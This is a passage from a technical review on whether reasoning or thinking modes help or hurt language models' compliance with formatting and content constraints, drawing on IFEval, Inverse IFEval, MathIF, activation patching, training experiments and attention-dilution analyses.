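|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Precision | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.21 |
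| Neutral | 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Relevance, as measured by the cross-encoder, barely predicts whether a model will satisfy a Planning constraint. Even the Neutral correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in compliance. For Precision, the correlation is positive with one measure and negative with the other, so it is unclear whether discussing the rule goes with more compliance or less.

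The average relevance for Planning was 2.82 in traces from the 39 cases where thinking turned a pass into a failure, the highest of any group. It was 1.28 in the 73 cases where thinking turned a failure into a pass. Senthil Kumar suggests an "execution gap", in which the model reasons about the rule but does not follow its plan when it writes the answer.

In one of the worked examples, the prompt asked for two poems totaling at least 300 words. Qwen3-1.7B planned two poems of at least 150 words each, but wrote only 247 words in all and ended with "Word count: 300".

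The other example is a failure of reasoning. Asked for a staff evaluation rubric with fewer than six uses of the letter i, Qwen3-4B checked its planned headings and phrases letter by letter. It found an i in "Teamwork", which has none, and missed several real ones. It then counted only the headings to reach a total of five, and wrote a rubric with 69 uses of the letter. The trace scored as relevant because it discussed the rule at length, even though its plan could not have worked.

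Relevance therefore measures whether a trace discusses a constraint, but is weak evidence of whether it does so correctly. If models reason more about constraints that they find hard, helpful reasoning could still be correlated with a higher failure rate. Since all the traces come from runs with thinking on, the correlations can't show whether reasoning caused the Planning gain, but they are evidence against the idea that models usually fail Planning constraints because they never considered them.

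### Activation patching

The third analysis looked inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In activation patching, a researcher copies one component's output from a successful run into a failed one. If the failed run then succeeds, the copied output probably carried information that mattered.

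Senthil Kumar used 215 cases in which switching thinking on or off changed whether a Qwen3 model met a constraint. In the 59 Planning cases, each patch copied states from the successful run with thinking on into the failed run with thinking off. In the 156 Precision cases, it copied them from the run with thinking off into the run with thinking on. Each patch changed one component in one layer, and only while the model processed the prompt. The model then wrote a complete new response.

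At least one patch restored compliance in 52% of the Precision cases and 31% of the Planning cases. Averaged over all the patches, the gap between Precision and Planning was smallest in the 1.7B model (about 32% against 23%) and largest in the 14B model (about 43% against 14%). Senthil Kumar thinks this suggests that the information needed for Precision is often already present once the model has read the prompt, while some of the benefit for Planning depends on later reasoning.

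This interpretation has a basic problem. Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so its internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The prompts for the two modes are identical until the end, where the version with thinking off adds an empty pair of trace markers. The states for the shared text should therefore be the same in both modes. Senthil Kumar patched only those states, so each patch should have replaced them with copies of themselves, apart from tiny rounding differences.

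Those rounding differences could still change the outcome. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical change can make the model pick the other one, and everything after that point may differ. Some failed runs would then succeed on a second attempt whatever the researcher copied. The results look much like what this would produce. Patching attention had almost the same effect as patching the MLP, and the gap between Precision and Planning was similar at every depth. In cases that at least one patch restored, on average more than three quarters of the patches did so.

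The gap may come from the difference in modes. The new Precision responses had thinking on, so they included a long trace with many points where a small difference could change the text. The new Planning responses had thinking off and were probably much shorter.

Senthil Kumar does not report how often the failed cases succeed when rerun without a patch. Without this control, the experiment is very weak evidence about where either kind of failure arises.

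### Four patterns in individual answers

Li and colleagues approached the question by reading outputs. They examined all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench, focusing on cases in which step-by-step reasoning had changed whether the model met a constraint. They describe four patterns:

- Reasoning helps with format and structure, such as valid JSON or an answer in double quotation marks.
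- Reasoning helps with exact wording, such as using the letter q six times or leaving out the final full stop.
- Reasoning hurts when the model concentrates on content and neglects simple rules, for example by exceeding a word limit or using capitals in a lowercase answer.
- Reasoning hurts when the model adds unnecessary material, such as an English translation in an answer that must be entirely in another language.

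In one success reported by Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to name a fashion company, put the name in double angle brackets and repeat the request before answering. Without reasoning, the model described what it was about to do but did not repeat the request. With reasoning, it repeated the request and formatted the name correctly. Li and colleagues say that the reasoning worked like a checklist, but the trace they print never mentions repeating the request. In the trace, the model also settles on the name "Cipher", while its answer proposes "Thread". The trace therefore gives little reason to credit the success to the reasoning.

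Li and colleagues describe one failure on a prompt for a magazine advertisement for a hotel booking service. The model had to repeat the whole request first and avoid commas. With reasoning, it noted both rules but copied a sentence from the request that contained a comma. Without reasoning, it left that sentence out and passed both checks. Li and colleagues blame too much attention to structure. A simpler explanation is that the two constraints conflicted, and the model lost a point with reasoning because it copied the request more faithfully.

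These patterns only partly agree with Senthil Kumar's groups:

| Constraint | Effect of reasoning (Li and colleagues) | Effect of thinking (Senthil Kumar) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a letter | Helps | Helps |
| No commas | Hurts | Hurts |
| All lowercase | Hurts | Hurts |
| A given language | Hurts | Hurts |
| Number of words | Hurts | Helps |
| Answer in double quotation marks | Helps | Hurts |
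| Repeating the request | Examples of both | Hurts |
| Exact last phrase | Examples of both | Hurts |
| JSON | Helps | No stable direction |

The findings conflict most over exact wording, which Li and colleagues list as a strength of reasoning and Senthil Kumar finds to be its main weakness. Besides the fashion company, Li and colleagues give the example of a cover letter that had to end with an exact phrase containing a phone number. Claude added a full stop when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it noted that nothing could follow the number and left the full stop out. This is a more convincing success than the fashion company, but Qwen3 consistently did worse with reasoning on this type of constraint.

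Both findings could be true. Reasoning can correct some answers within a type of constraint while making a larger number of others worse, and a manual reading will find examples of each. Li and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurred, so their examples can't show the net effect. Senthil Kumar's counts are better evidence of the net effect on each type of constraint, but they cover only Qwen3 and Hunyuan, while all the worked examples from Li and colleagues come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same counts for Claude would show whether reasoning helps stronger models with exact wording.

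The fourth pattern has less support than the others. Its only worked example is the Italian haiku, where the commas appeared in the reasoning rather than in the answer.

### Instructions that go against training habits

Some instructions are hard because they require a model to do something its training discouraged. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 such prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, and uses language models to judge the responses. The paper reports that the judges were 98% accurate against scores verified by human experts.

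The table compares English scores for the separate Instruct and Thinking models that replaced Qwen3's two modes.

| Type of prompt | 235B Instruct | 235B Thinking | 30B Instruct | 30B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer some questions wrongly on purpose | 21.9 | 58.4 | 14.3 | 57.4 |
| Include deliberate errors in the text | 35.7 | 56.6 | 14.0 | 47.3 |
| Avoid usual formatting, such as lists | 21.7 | 57.9 | 16.0 | 31.3 |
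| Answer from a text that contradicts the facts | 51.9 | 68.5 | 45.7 | 72.2 |
| Follow instructions that change partway through | 59.3 | 64.8 | 39.5 | 60.5 |
| Answer a simple question disguised as a standard problem | 46.8 | 40.3 | 38.1 | 47.6 |
| Write code without comments | 85.4 | 79.7 | 76.4 | 75.6 |
| Notice that a question is flawed | 34.8 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 11.1 |
| Overall | 40.3 | 54.2 | 30.4 | 49.2 |

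The Thinking models lead overall by 14 and 19 points, and by 27 and 30 points in Chinese, though differences in training may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also ran Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, a ByteDance model, in several modes, and it also scored highest with thinking on. They suggest that thinking lets a model reflect on habits from its training and override them.

The two largest average gains fit the Planning pattern. In one example, the model is given ten easy questions and told to get exactly five right, so it has to decide in advance which ones to get wrong. In another, it must write three sentences containing one, two and three typing errors. In both cases, the model can plan its errors before it starts to write.

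The gain on unusual formatting is harder to reconcile with the Precision losses. Giving advice without lists or paragraph breaks requires a model to suppress a habit throughout the answer, much like avoiding commas. Reasoning may help more with formatting because a model can rule out lists once but has to avoid commas in almost every sentence. None of these studies tests that explanation.

Thinking models do far worse on flawed questions. In one prompt, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose how many they assemble in 20 days. The correct answer, 1,520, is not among the options, which run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good response points out the mistake. On another flawed question, Claude 4 Opus with thinking correctly worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, found no such option and chose 45. But these prompts contain no explicit instruction to look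 for errors, so a low score reflects poor judgement more than a failure to follow an instruction.

### Counting and spelling outside instruction following

Thinking usually helps models answer plain counting questions, as we would expect if it helps with Planning constraints by helping models count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports 12 comparisons in which models counted between 1 and 20 target items in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Without thinking, accuracy dropped sharply as the number of items rose, even in short passages. With thinking, it stayed high over a wider range but still fell when a long passage contained many items.

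This is what one would expect if a thinking model finds the items one at a time. If it misses each of N items independently with probability γ, its chance of a correct count is about

(1 − γ)^N.

With a per-item error rate (γ) of 1%, the model counts 20 items correctly 82% of the time. In a longer passage where γ is 5%, its accuracy falls to 36%.

The benefit varies by model. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how far models could count reliably. Reasoning raised this limit by 64% and 113% in two models, left it unchanged in two others, and lowered it by 40% in a fifth, which recounted the items in groups and ran out of tokens.

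Counting items in a passage is also easier to plan than controlling the length of one's own text. *LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark of length instructions, found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini tended to do better. However, it compares separately trained models and describes planning before writing as only one possible reason for their lead. But Alibaba's LengthCtrl scores for Qwen3-32B fell when thinking was turned on, perhaps because LengthCtrl rewards an exact length rather than a minimum.

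Constraints on letters pose an additional problem, because models process tokens rather than characters. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on six kinds of question about the characters in words and random strings. With thinking off, the models gave the right length for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token but only 46.2% of words split into six or more tokens. With thinking on, the figures were 100% and 75%. The two sets of figures cover different models, but spelling out a word in the reasoning trace is a plausible way to overcome this problem and could also help with constraints on letter frequency.

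Larni and colleagues conclude that thinking can help, hurt or make no difference, with one model as the main example of each. Two of the three examples are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored much higher with thinking on, but the "off" setting did not stop it from reasoning, and 37.7% of its responses in that setting had no readable answer. Gemma4-31B, a Google model, scored almost the same in both modes, but it logged zero thinking tokens even with thinking on, so the switch may not have worked.

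That leaves Qwen3.6-27B. These are its scores when the prompt included four worked examples:

| Task | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the characters in a string | 98.0 | 100.0 | +2.0 |
| Check whether a string contains a letter | 98.1 | 99.0 | +0.9 |
| Find the longest string in a list | 97.5 | 96.5 | −1.0 |
| Count the edits needed to turn one string into another | 32.8 | 29.8 | −3.0 |
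| Recognise palindromes | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |
| Copy the text between two character positions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Almost all of the palindrome loss came from true palindromes that the model rejected. It recognised 363 of 400 palindromes with thinking off and 309 with it on, while its accuracy on other strings stayed close to 100%. When the prompt contained no examples, thinking instead raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. The examples presumably gave answers without any reasoning, which may have led the model to reason less carefully before answering. Comparing its reasoning traces with and without the examples would test this.

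## How training for reasoning changes compliance in mathematics

Most of the results so far come from writing tasks, such as letters and poems, which need little reasoning. Any harm to compliance should be easier to see in mathematics, where reasoning models get much of their training. MathIF, a benchmark that Fu and colleagues released in May 2025 and published at the ACL conference in July 2026, adds constraints to maths problems. The best of 23 reasoning models satisfied every constraint in only about half of the prompts. Fu and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning makes models less compliant, but their own training runs show a clear loss in only one of four models. The strong scores of the Qwen3 family suggest that developers can avoid much of the loss by also training models to follow instructions.

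### How MathIF combines problems and constraints

MathIF has 420 prompts, each with a different problem. Ninety of the problems come from each of GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH-500 (school competition problems), Minerva (university-level science and mathematics) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems). The other 60 are the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025.

Programs check 15 types of constraint, most of them familiar from IFEval:

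| Category | Types of constraint |
|---|---|
| Length | At least, around or at most a given number of words |
| Lexical | Keywords to include; frequency of a word; forbidden words; a given language |
| Format | Number of bullet points; minimum number of highlighted sections; number of marked sections; all capitals; all lowercase; frequency of words in capitals; no commas |
| Affix | Exact last phrase; answer in double quotation marks; repeating the request first |

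Seven of these types belong to Senthil Kumar's Precision group, where thinking lowered compliance, and only two (number of words and highlighted sections) belong to the Planning group. If thinking affects these groups the same way in mathematics, MathIF is weighted towards constraints that reasoning makes harder to follow.

A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. Fu and colleagues listed the possible pairs and triples of constraints, removed those that clashed or were too similar, and drew 30 pairs and 15 triples at random from the rest. They also checked by hand that no constraint contradicted its maths problem.

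The check may have missed a conflict between requiring all capitals and requiring \boxed{}, a typesetting command that works only in lowercase. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, describe MathIF prompts that also ask for the result inside \boxed{}. If such a prompt demanded all capitals, a plain text check would fail any boxed result. For their tests with thinking on, they replaced the original checks on capitals with ones that allow for typesetting commands.

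### Scores of 23 reasoning models

The table shows 13 of the 23 models, with hard accuracy on the easiest and hardest sources in the last two columns.

| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Hard, GSM8K | Hard, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.71 | 67.06 | 71.11 | 20.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.05 | 61.43 | 66.67 | 21.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 | 62.82 | 73.33 | 18.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.62 | 60.91 | 57.78 | 26.67 |
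| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.43 | 61.07 | 55.56 | 20.00 |
| QwQ-32B | 40.24 | 59.99 | 60.00 | 16.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.86 | 57.34 | 56.67 | 20.00 |
| OlympicCoder-32B | 35.95 | 57.97 | 36.67 | 38.33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.86 | 50.44 | 36.67 | 13.33 |
| s1-32B | 20.95 | 41.78 | 33.33 | 13.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14 | 36.62 | 32.22 | 11.67 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.47 | 35.52 | 15.56 | 18.33 |
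| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.05 | 25.60 | 12.22 | 8.33 |

All seven models with 32B or more parameters scored below Qwen3-4B, which passed 185 of 420 prompts. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much, since Qwen3-32B passed 184 and a score near 45% on this many prompts has a margin of error of about five percentage points. But Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B passed only 65, so a large model can still do very badly.

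Compliance was lower on harder problems. Averaged over the 23 models, hard accuracy was 39.5% on GSM8K, 31.6% on Minerva, 25.3% on MATH-500, 20.2% on OlympiadBench and 16.7% on AIME. Difficulty can't be the only cause, because models did better on average on Minerva than on MATH-500, and OlympicCoder-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B did slightly better on AIME than on GSM8K. Harder problems also need longer solutions, which give models more chances to break a rule with a stray comma or capital letter.

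The effect of adding constraints is less clear. Qwen3-14B satisfied every constraint on 63.6% of prompts with one constraint, 40.7% with two and 47.9% with three. Its soft accuracy was highest with three, at 76.9%. Fu and colleagues suggest that adding constraints may help a model follow each one. More likely, the 15 triples of constraints happened to contain easier ones than the 30 pairs.

The leaderboard alone can't show that reasoning lowered compliance, because it has no matching models that answer directly. A score of 50% might only mean that the task is hard. Yamashita and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3-0.6B, with thinking off and on. With thinking on, hard accuracy fell from 31.2% to 25.2%, while task accuracy rose from 13.8% to 25.0%. These are the newest MathIF scores, from November 2026, but the model is small and dates from 2025.

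### Unfinished answers

Part of that six-point gap probably comes from reasoning traces that never ended. When thinking was on, Yamashita and colleagues counted a response as failing every check if its trace had no end marker. They also used greedy decoding, which risks endless repetition. Fu and colleagues capped responses at 16,384 tokens but do not say how they scored responses that reached the cap.

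The last column below, calculated from the published hard and soft scores, offers a clue. It gives the average share of constraints met by responses that failed at least one, counting only prompts with two or three constraints. A finished response that fails one constraint will often meet another, while an unfinished one gets no credit under the stricter rule.

| Qwen3-0.6B | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Constraints met in failed responses |
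|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off (Yamashita and colleagues) | 31.2 | 55.7 | 45% |
| Thinking on (Yamashita and colleagues) | 25.2 | 40.6 | 28% |
| Thinking on (Fu and colleagues) | 27.9 | 50.4 | 41% |

Many responses with thinking on may have failed every check because they never finished, which would explain the fall from 45% to 28%. Fu and colleagues reported 41%, so they probably either had fewer unfinished responses or did not fail them on every check. They sampled with some randomness, which makes endless repetition less likely.

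Even under a more lenient rule, a response that stops mid-trace can't end with a required phrase or close its quotation marks. Such cases would probably lower scores most on AIME, so they may explain some of the apparent effect of difficulty.

### How maths training could weaken compliance

In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the reward usually depends only on the result. Fu and colleagues used a common method, GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and a program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. Training then makes the answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

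Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Take the train question from earlier, with its ban on commas and capitals, and suppose the model writes four answers:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right speed, meets the constraints | 1 | +1 |
| Right speed, breaks them | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong speed, meets the constraints | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong speed, breaks them | 0 | −1 |

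Training favours correct answers equally whether or not they follow the instructions. It would raise compliance only if compliant answers were correct more often than non-compliant ones, and lower it if they were correct less often.

Most maths training data contains no such constraints, so training doesn't reward a model for following them. Compliance may fall because the same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, so updates that improve its maths can also change how it responds to other instructions.

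Supervised fine-tuning affects compliance more directly. The model learns to predict every token of the example, including the commas, capitals and layout. If thousands of examples share one style and none includes a constraint on style, the model may learn to write that way whatever the prompt requests. The instruction-following it learned earlier then weakens, because the new examples don't require it.

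Neither route is specific to reasoning. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) tested the reverse case by training a model with reinforcement learning on maths, then on instruction following alone. Compliance rose, but the model lost much of what it had gained in maths. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point largely preserved its maths ability only at the strongest setting, which also gave the smallest gain in compliance. Narrow training may therefore erode the skills it omits, and reasoning models may lose compliance simply because their training did not include instruction following.

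### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

To test the effect of training, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 base models, two general and two specialised in mathematics, on problems from DeepScaler, a set of about 40,000 maths problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they generated solutions with QwQ-32B and kept the 18,000 that were correct and had reasoning traces of at most 8,192 tokens. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct results, and in one variant they added a reward of 0.1 for using the special tokens that mark the reasoning trace.

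The table gives the number of MathIF prompts, out of 420, on which each model satisfied every constraint.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 67 | 39 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning | 33 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 33 | 32 | 30 | 36 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 40 | 44 | 35 | 33 |
| Reinforcement learning with format reward | 46 | 61 | 32 | 33 |

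Fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B's hard accuracy from 15.95% to 7.86%, or from 67 prompts passed to 33. If training had no effect, a drop this large would happen less than once in 1,000 times. After reinforcement learning alone, the model passed 23 fewer prompts, compared with 34 fewer after fine-tuning. Its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 13.6 to 23.1 with fine-tuning, and to 32.8 with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

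The other three models changed much less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 9.76% to 8.09% with fine-tuning, a loss of seven prompts, and chance would produce a gap that large about 40% of the time. The evidence of a loss is stronger for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose soft accuracy fell from 27.3 to 20.4 with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. Of the 16 trained models, 15 scored below their base model on both measures. That consistency is some evidence that training reduces compliance, but the four runs for each model share one base score, so a base score that was high by chance would make all four look like losses.

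A bigger problem is that these models' compliance was already low before training. After training, 12 of the 16 models passed between 30 and 36 prompts. A model that ignored the constraints altogether would probably score about the same, because some constraints, such as a minimum length or a ban on certain words, are easy to meet by accident. The three models that began at about 40 could hardly fall much further, so their small losses are weak evidence for or against harm.

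The format reward seems to have helped Qwen2.5-7B, which passed 61 prompts with it and 44 without. However, it rewarded the model for putting markers around its reasoning, not for following the user's constraints. Without those markers, a scorer can't remove the reasoning, so the improvement could reflect cleaner scoring rather than better compliance. The same problem could affect the leaderboard, where the few models that don't mark off their reasoning, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, had some of the lowest scores.

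Base models also can't show whether reasoning training overwrites earlier instruction training, since they haven't had any. Fu and colleagues offer better evidence on this from three reasoning models that other developers made by fine-tuning an Instruct model. They compared each with its starting point on IFEval and on FollowBench, a broader benchmark that they scored with GPT-4o-mini:

| Starting model | Reasoning model | IFEval | FollowBench |
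|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4 → 78.7 | 61.8 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 81.0 → 58.0 | 60.1 → 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0 → 57.1 | 59.1 → 46.7 |

These losses are far too large to be chance. The loss for s1-32B is especially striking because its developers used few reasoning examples. All three models had good instruction training before the new fine-tuning, so their losses are the strongest evidence that imitating long traces can undo that training. It is unclear whether the long reasoning caused the losses or whether fine-tuning on the same problems with short solutions would have done as much damage.

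### Training with a limit on response length

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B while limiting the length of its responses. A response that reached the limit earned no reward, which pushed the model towards shorter reasoning. The maths score is again the average of five benchmarks.

| Limit during training | Prompts passed | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Maths score |
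|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72 | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1k tokens | 80 | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2k tokens | 69 | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4k tokens | 71 | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8k tokens | 60 | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

Soft accuracy falls at every step as the limit rises, but hard accuracy rises slightly between 2k and 4k, although Fu and colleagues report that both decline consistently. Even the widest gap, between 80 prompts and 60, would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Maths scores stop improving at 4k.

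The run with a 4k limit fits poorly with the claim that better reasoning reduces compliance. Its maths score rose by 3.9 points over the starting model, while it passed only one fewer compliance prompt. All four runs rewarded only correct results, so this kind of reward does not always produce a measurable loss of compliance.

Longer reasoning may be the cause where compliance fell, and Fu and colleagues also tested this by lengthening traces and repeating the constraints. But the token limit in training also meant that the four models in effect learned from different problems, because a model that had to finish within 1,000 tokens was rewarded mostly on problems that need little working. A model that reasons briefly is also less likely to reach the 16,384-token cap when it is tested on MathIF.

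### What Qwen3's training added

Qwen3 models had the highest hard accuracy in all three of MathIF's size classes (up to 4B, roughly 7B to 14B, and 32B or more). Alibaba also trained them with long reasoning traces and rewards for correct results, so neither necessarily leads to a low score. Qwen3's higher accuracy may come from the training that followed.

The first two of Qwen3's four training stages resemble Fu and colleagues' combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the first stage, Alibaba removed problems that an ordinary model could solve without reasoning, along with solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed. It also kept this stage short, so that the model would learn patterns of reasoning that later training could still change.

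The model itself wrote the new traces for the third stage's mixture of examples, so imitating them was less likely to disturb its reasoning.

According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the fourth stage began rewarding responses for meeting requirements on content, format, length and structured output. Rules scored the requirements a program could check. For other tasks, a language model compared the response with a reference answer, or a model trained on human preferences scored it. A correct result in the wrong form could now score lower than one in the right form, whereas form made no difference to the reward in the four-answer example above.

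The last two stages of training raised Qwen3-32B's IFEval score with thinking on by 12 points but slightly lowered its reasoning scores. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 83.8 to 81.4, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 68.4 to 65.7. The Qwen Team suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and they accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

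Qwen3-14B, the best model on MathIF, is one of the smaller Qwen3 models trained by distillation from larger ones, in two phases. First, the small model learns to imitate responses that larger models wrote with thinking on and off. Then it writes its own responses, and training brings its probabilities for each next token closer to those of a larger model. The second phase corrects the small model on text it would actually produce, while ordinary fine-tuning uses only text written by others.

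DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also learned by imitating a stronger model, but it passed 165 prompts, compared with 213 for Qwen3-14B. Imitation can evidently teach compliance as well as reasoning if the teacher complies with instructions and the examples require it. However, this comparison can't isolate the reason for the gap, because the two models differ in base model, teacher and distillation method.

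Yamashita and colleagues tested the role of the reward more directly. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, with thinking on, on maths problems that carried constraints. When the reward was the share of checks passed, with correctness counting as one check, hard accuracy on MathIF rose from 25.2% to 70.5% and task accuracy rose from 25.0% to 38.8%. When the model was rewarded only for a correct result that met every constraint, hard accuracy rose to 41.9% and task accuracy to 27.1%.

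The training used 14 of MathIF's 15 constraint types in the benchmark's own wording, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar instructions. Yamashita and colleagues showed that maths and compliance can improve together when training rewards both. But they did not train a model on the same prompts with a reward for correctness alone, so their results don't show how much compliance such a model would have lost.

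## Whether long reasoning draws attention away from the instruction

Long reasoning may make models lose track of a constraint, but the evidence that it does so by drawing attention away from the instruction is weak. Li and colleagues found that models' attention to the constraints was lower when they answered after reasoning, but part of that drop occurs simply because attention is divided among more tokens. On math problems, Fu and colleagues found lower compliance after longer traces, and higher compliance when they repeated the constraint just before the answer. On IFEval, however, the length of the reasoning barely predicts compliance.

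### Why a longer context dilutes attention

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens. At each position, the model computes a score for every token so far. It then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The weights are positive and sum to one. The model uses them to average the information stored at the tokens, so a token with a weight of 0.2 counts twenty times as much as one with a weight of 0.01. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own scores.

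Because the weights sum to one, every new token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a 100-token prompt contains a 20-token constraint and all the scores are equal, which is called uniform attention. After t generated tokens, the constraint's share of the weight is

20 / (100 + t),

which is 4% after 400 tokens and 0.25% after 8,000. This effect is called dilution.

Trained models attend to some tokens more than others, and they can counter dilution by giving important tokens higher scores. If each constraint token scored 4.6 higher than every other token, it would get about 100 times the weight, and the constraint would still receive about 20% of the attention after 8,000 tokens. Dilution is therefore a reason to expect trouble with long traces, but whether that trouble occurs depends on the scores a model has learned to give.

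Some evidence suggests that models keep attending to reasoning they have finished. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested open models on several problems within one query. The models kept 10% to 16.5% of their attention on earlier problems that no longer mattered, and their performance got worse. That result concerns task accuracy, though, and compliance with a formatting rule might not decline in the same way.

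### Constraint attention in direct and reasoned answers

Li and colleagues measured attention to the words in each prompt that stated a constraint, which GPT-4o had marked. The tested model answered each prompt twice, once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. The comparison covers only the answer tokens, not the reasoning tokens.

Let C be the set of constraint tokens in the prompt, and let aⱼ(l, t) be the weight that layer l gives to token j at step t, averaged over the layer's heads. The constraint attention at that layer and step is

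α(l, t) = [sum of aⱼ(l, t) over every j in C] / |C|,

where |C| is the number of constraint tokens. Averaging α(l, t) over all the answer's tokens gives β(l). The attention drop is then

Δβ(l) = β(l) in the direct answer − β(l) in the reasoned answer.

Attention to the constraints dropped in most cases. On average, the drop was larger when reasoning had reduced compliance than when it had improved it, especially in the early and middle layers. When reasoning improved compliance, this attention also often rose as the model began its answer. Li and colleagues conclude that low attention to the constraints predicts the failures that reasoning causes.

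A positive drop is not informative by itself, because a longer context automatically lowers the average weight. In the earlier example of a 100-token prompt, with uniform attention and a 200-token answer, each constraint token gets an average weight of 0.0055 if the model answers directly and 0.0017 if a 400-token chain of thought comes first. Constraint attention falls by about 70%, even though the model weights all tokens equally in both cases.

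The gap in attention between wins and losses is more useful, since both include reasoning. Li and colleagues plot this gap layer by layer for two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on IFEval and ComplexBench. Longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the gap, because the correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance was between 0.00 and 0.09 for these models on each benchmark. If lower attention did cause the losses, the content of the reasoning probably mattered more than its length.

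But lower attention could also be a result of breaking the constraint. Some constraints require the model to copy text from the prompt, such as repeating the request or ending with an exact phrase, and the model has to attend to text to copy it. For these constraints, only the direct answer copies the text in a loss, so the drop in attention is large, while only the reasoned answer copies it in a win. Losses would then show larger drops even if attention had nothing to do with why the model failed. A simple check would be to leave out the constraints that involve copying.

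The measure also counts only attention to the prompt. A model that writes "remember, no commas" at the end of its reasoning can attend to that reminder instead of the original instruction. Its constraint attention would then fall even though the rule still influenced the answer.

A model can evidently attend too much to its constraints as well as too little. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks they had already solved and added constraints that the models' own correct solutions already met. The models attended significantly more to the constraints when they failed the task than when they succeeded. This doesn't contradict the finding from Li and colleagues, because these models failed at the task rather than the constraints.

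Longer reasoning can increase attention to part of a prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, studied models that answer questions about images. Reasoning models attended less to the image and more to the text of the instruction than similar models that answered directly. When Liu and colleagues made a model reason for longer by adjusting its internal states, its attention moved further from the image and towards the instruction, particularly the end of it. Dilution alone would not produce this increase, though the instruction here was a question about the image rather than a formatting rule.

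### Compliance after longer traces

Fu and colleagues sorted each model's responses to MathIF into six bins by the number of tokens in the reasoning trace. Hard and soft accuracy both fell as traces got longer in all three models for which they show results (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B). Fu and colleagues suggest that a longer trace puts the constraint further from the final answer, which weakens the model's attention to the constraint.

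Problem difficulty could produce the same pattern, because hard problems lead to both longer traces and more failures. Suppose the shortest bin contained 80% primary-school and 20% AIME problems, and the longest bin the reverse. Given the models' average hard accuracy on each kind (39.5% and 16.7%), compliance would fall from 35% to 21% between the two bins even if trace length had no effect. But AIME problems may lower compliance because their traces are long, and we can't tell from the binned results which explanation is right.

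Other experiments confirm that trace length depends heavily on the problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked models to keep their reasoning on primary-school maths problems to a set number of tokens. Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when the target was 256 and 735 when it was 1,024, so quadrupling the target lengthened the trace by only 70%. Long traces also went with wrong answers in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), where models were right more than 80% of the time when their traces had fewer than 256 tokens and less than 30% of the time when they had more than 1,024. A long trace is often a sign that a model is struggling, and it may then break constraints for reasons unrelated to attention.

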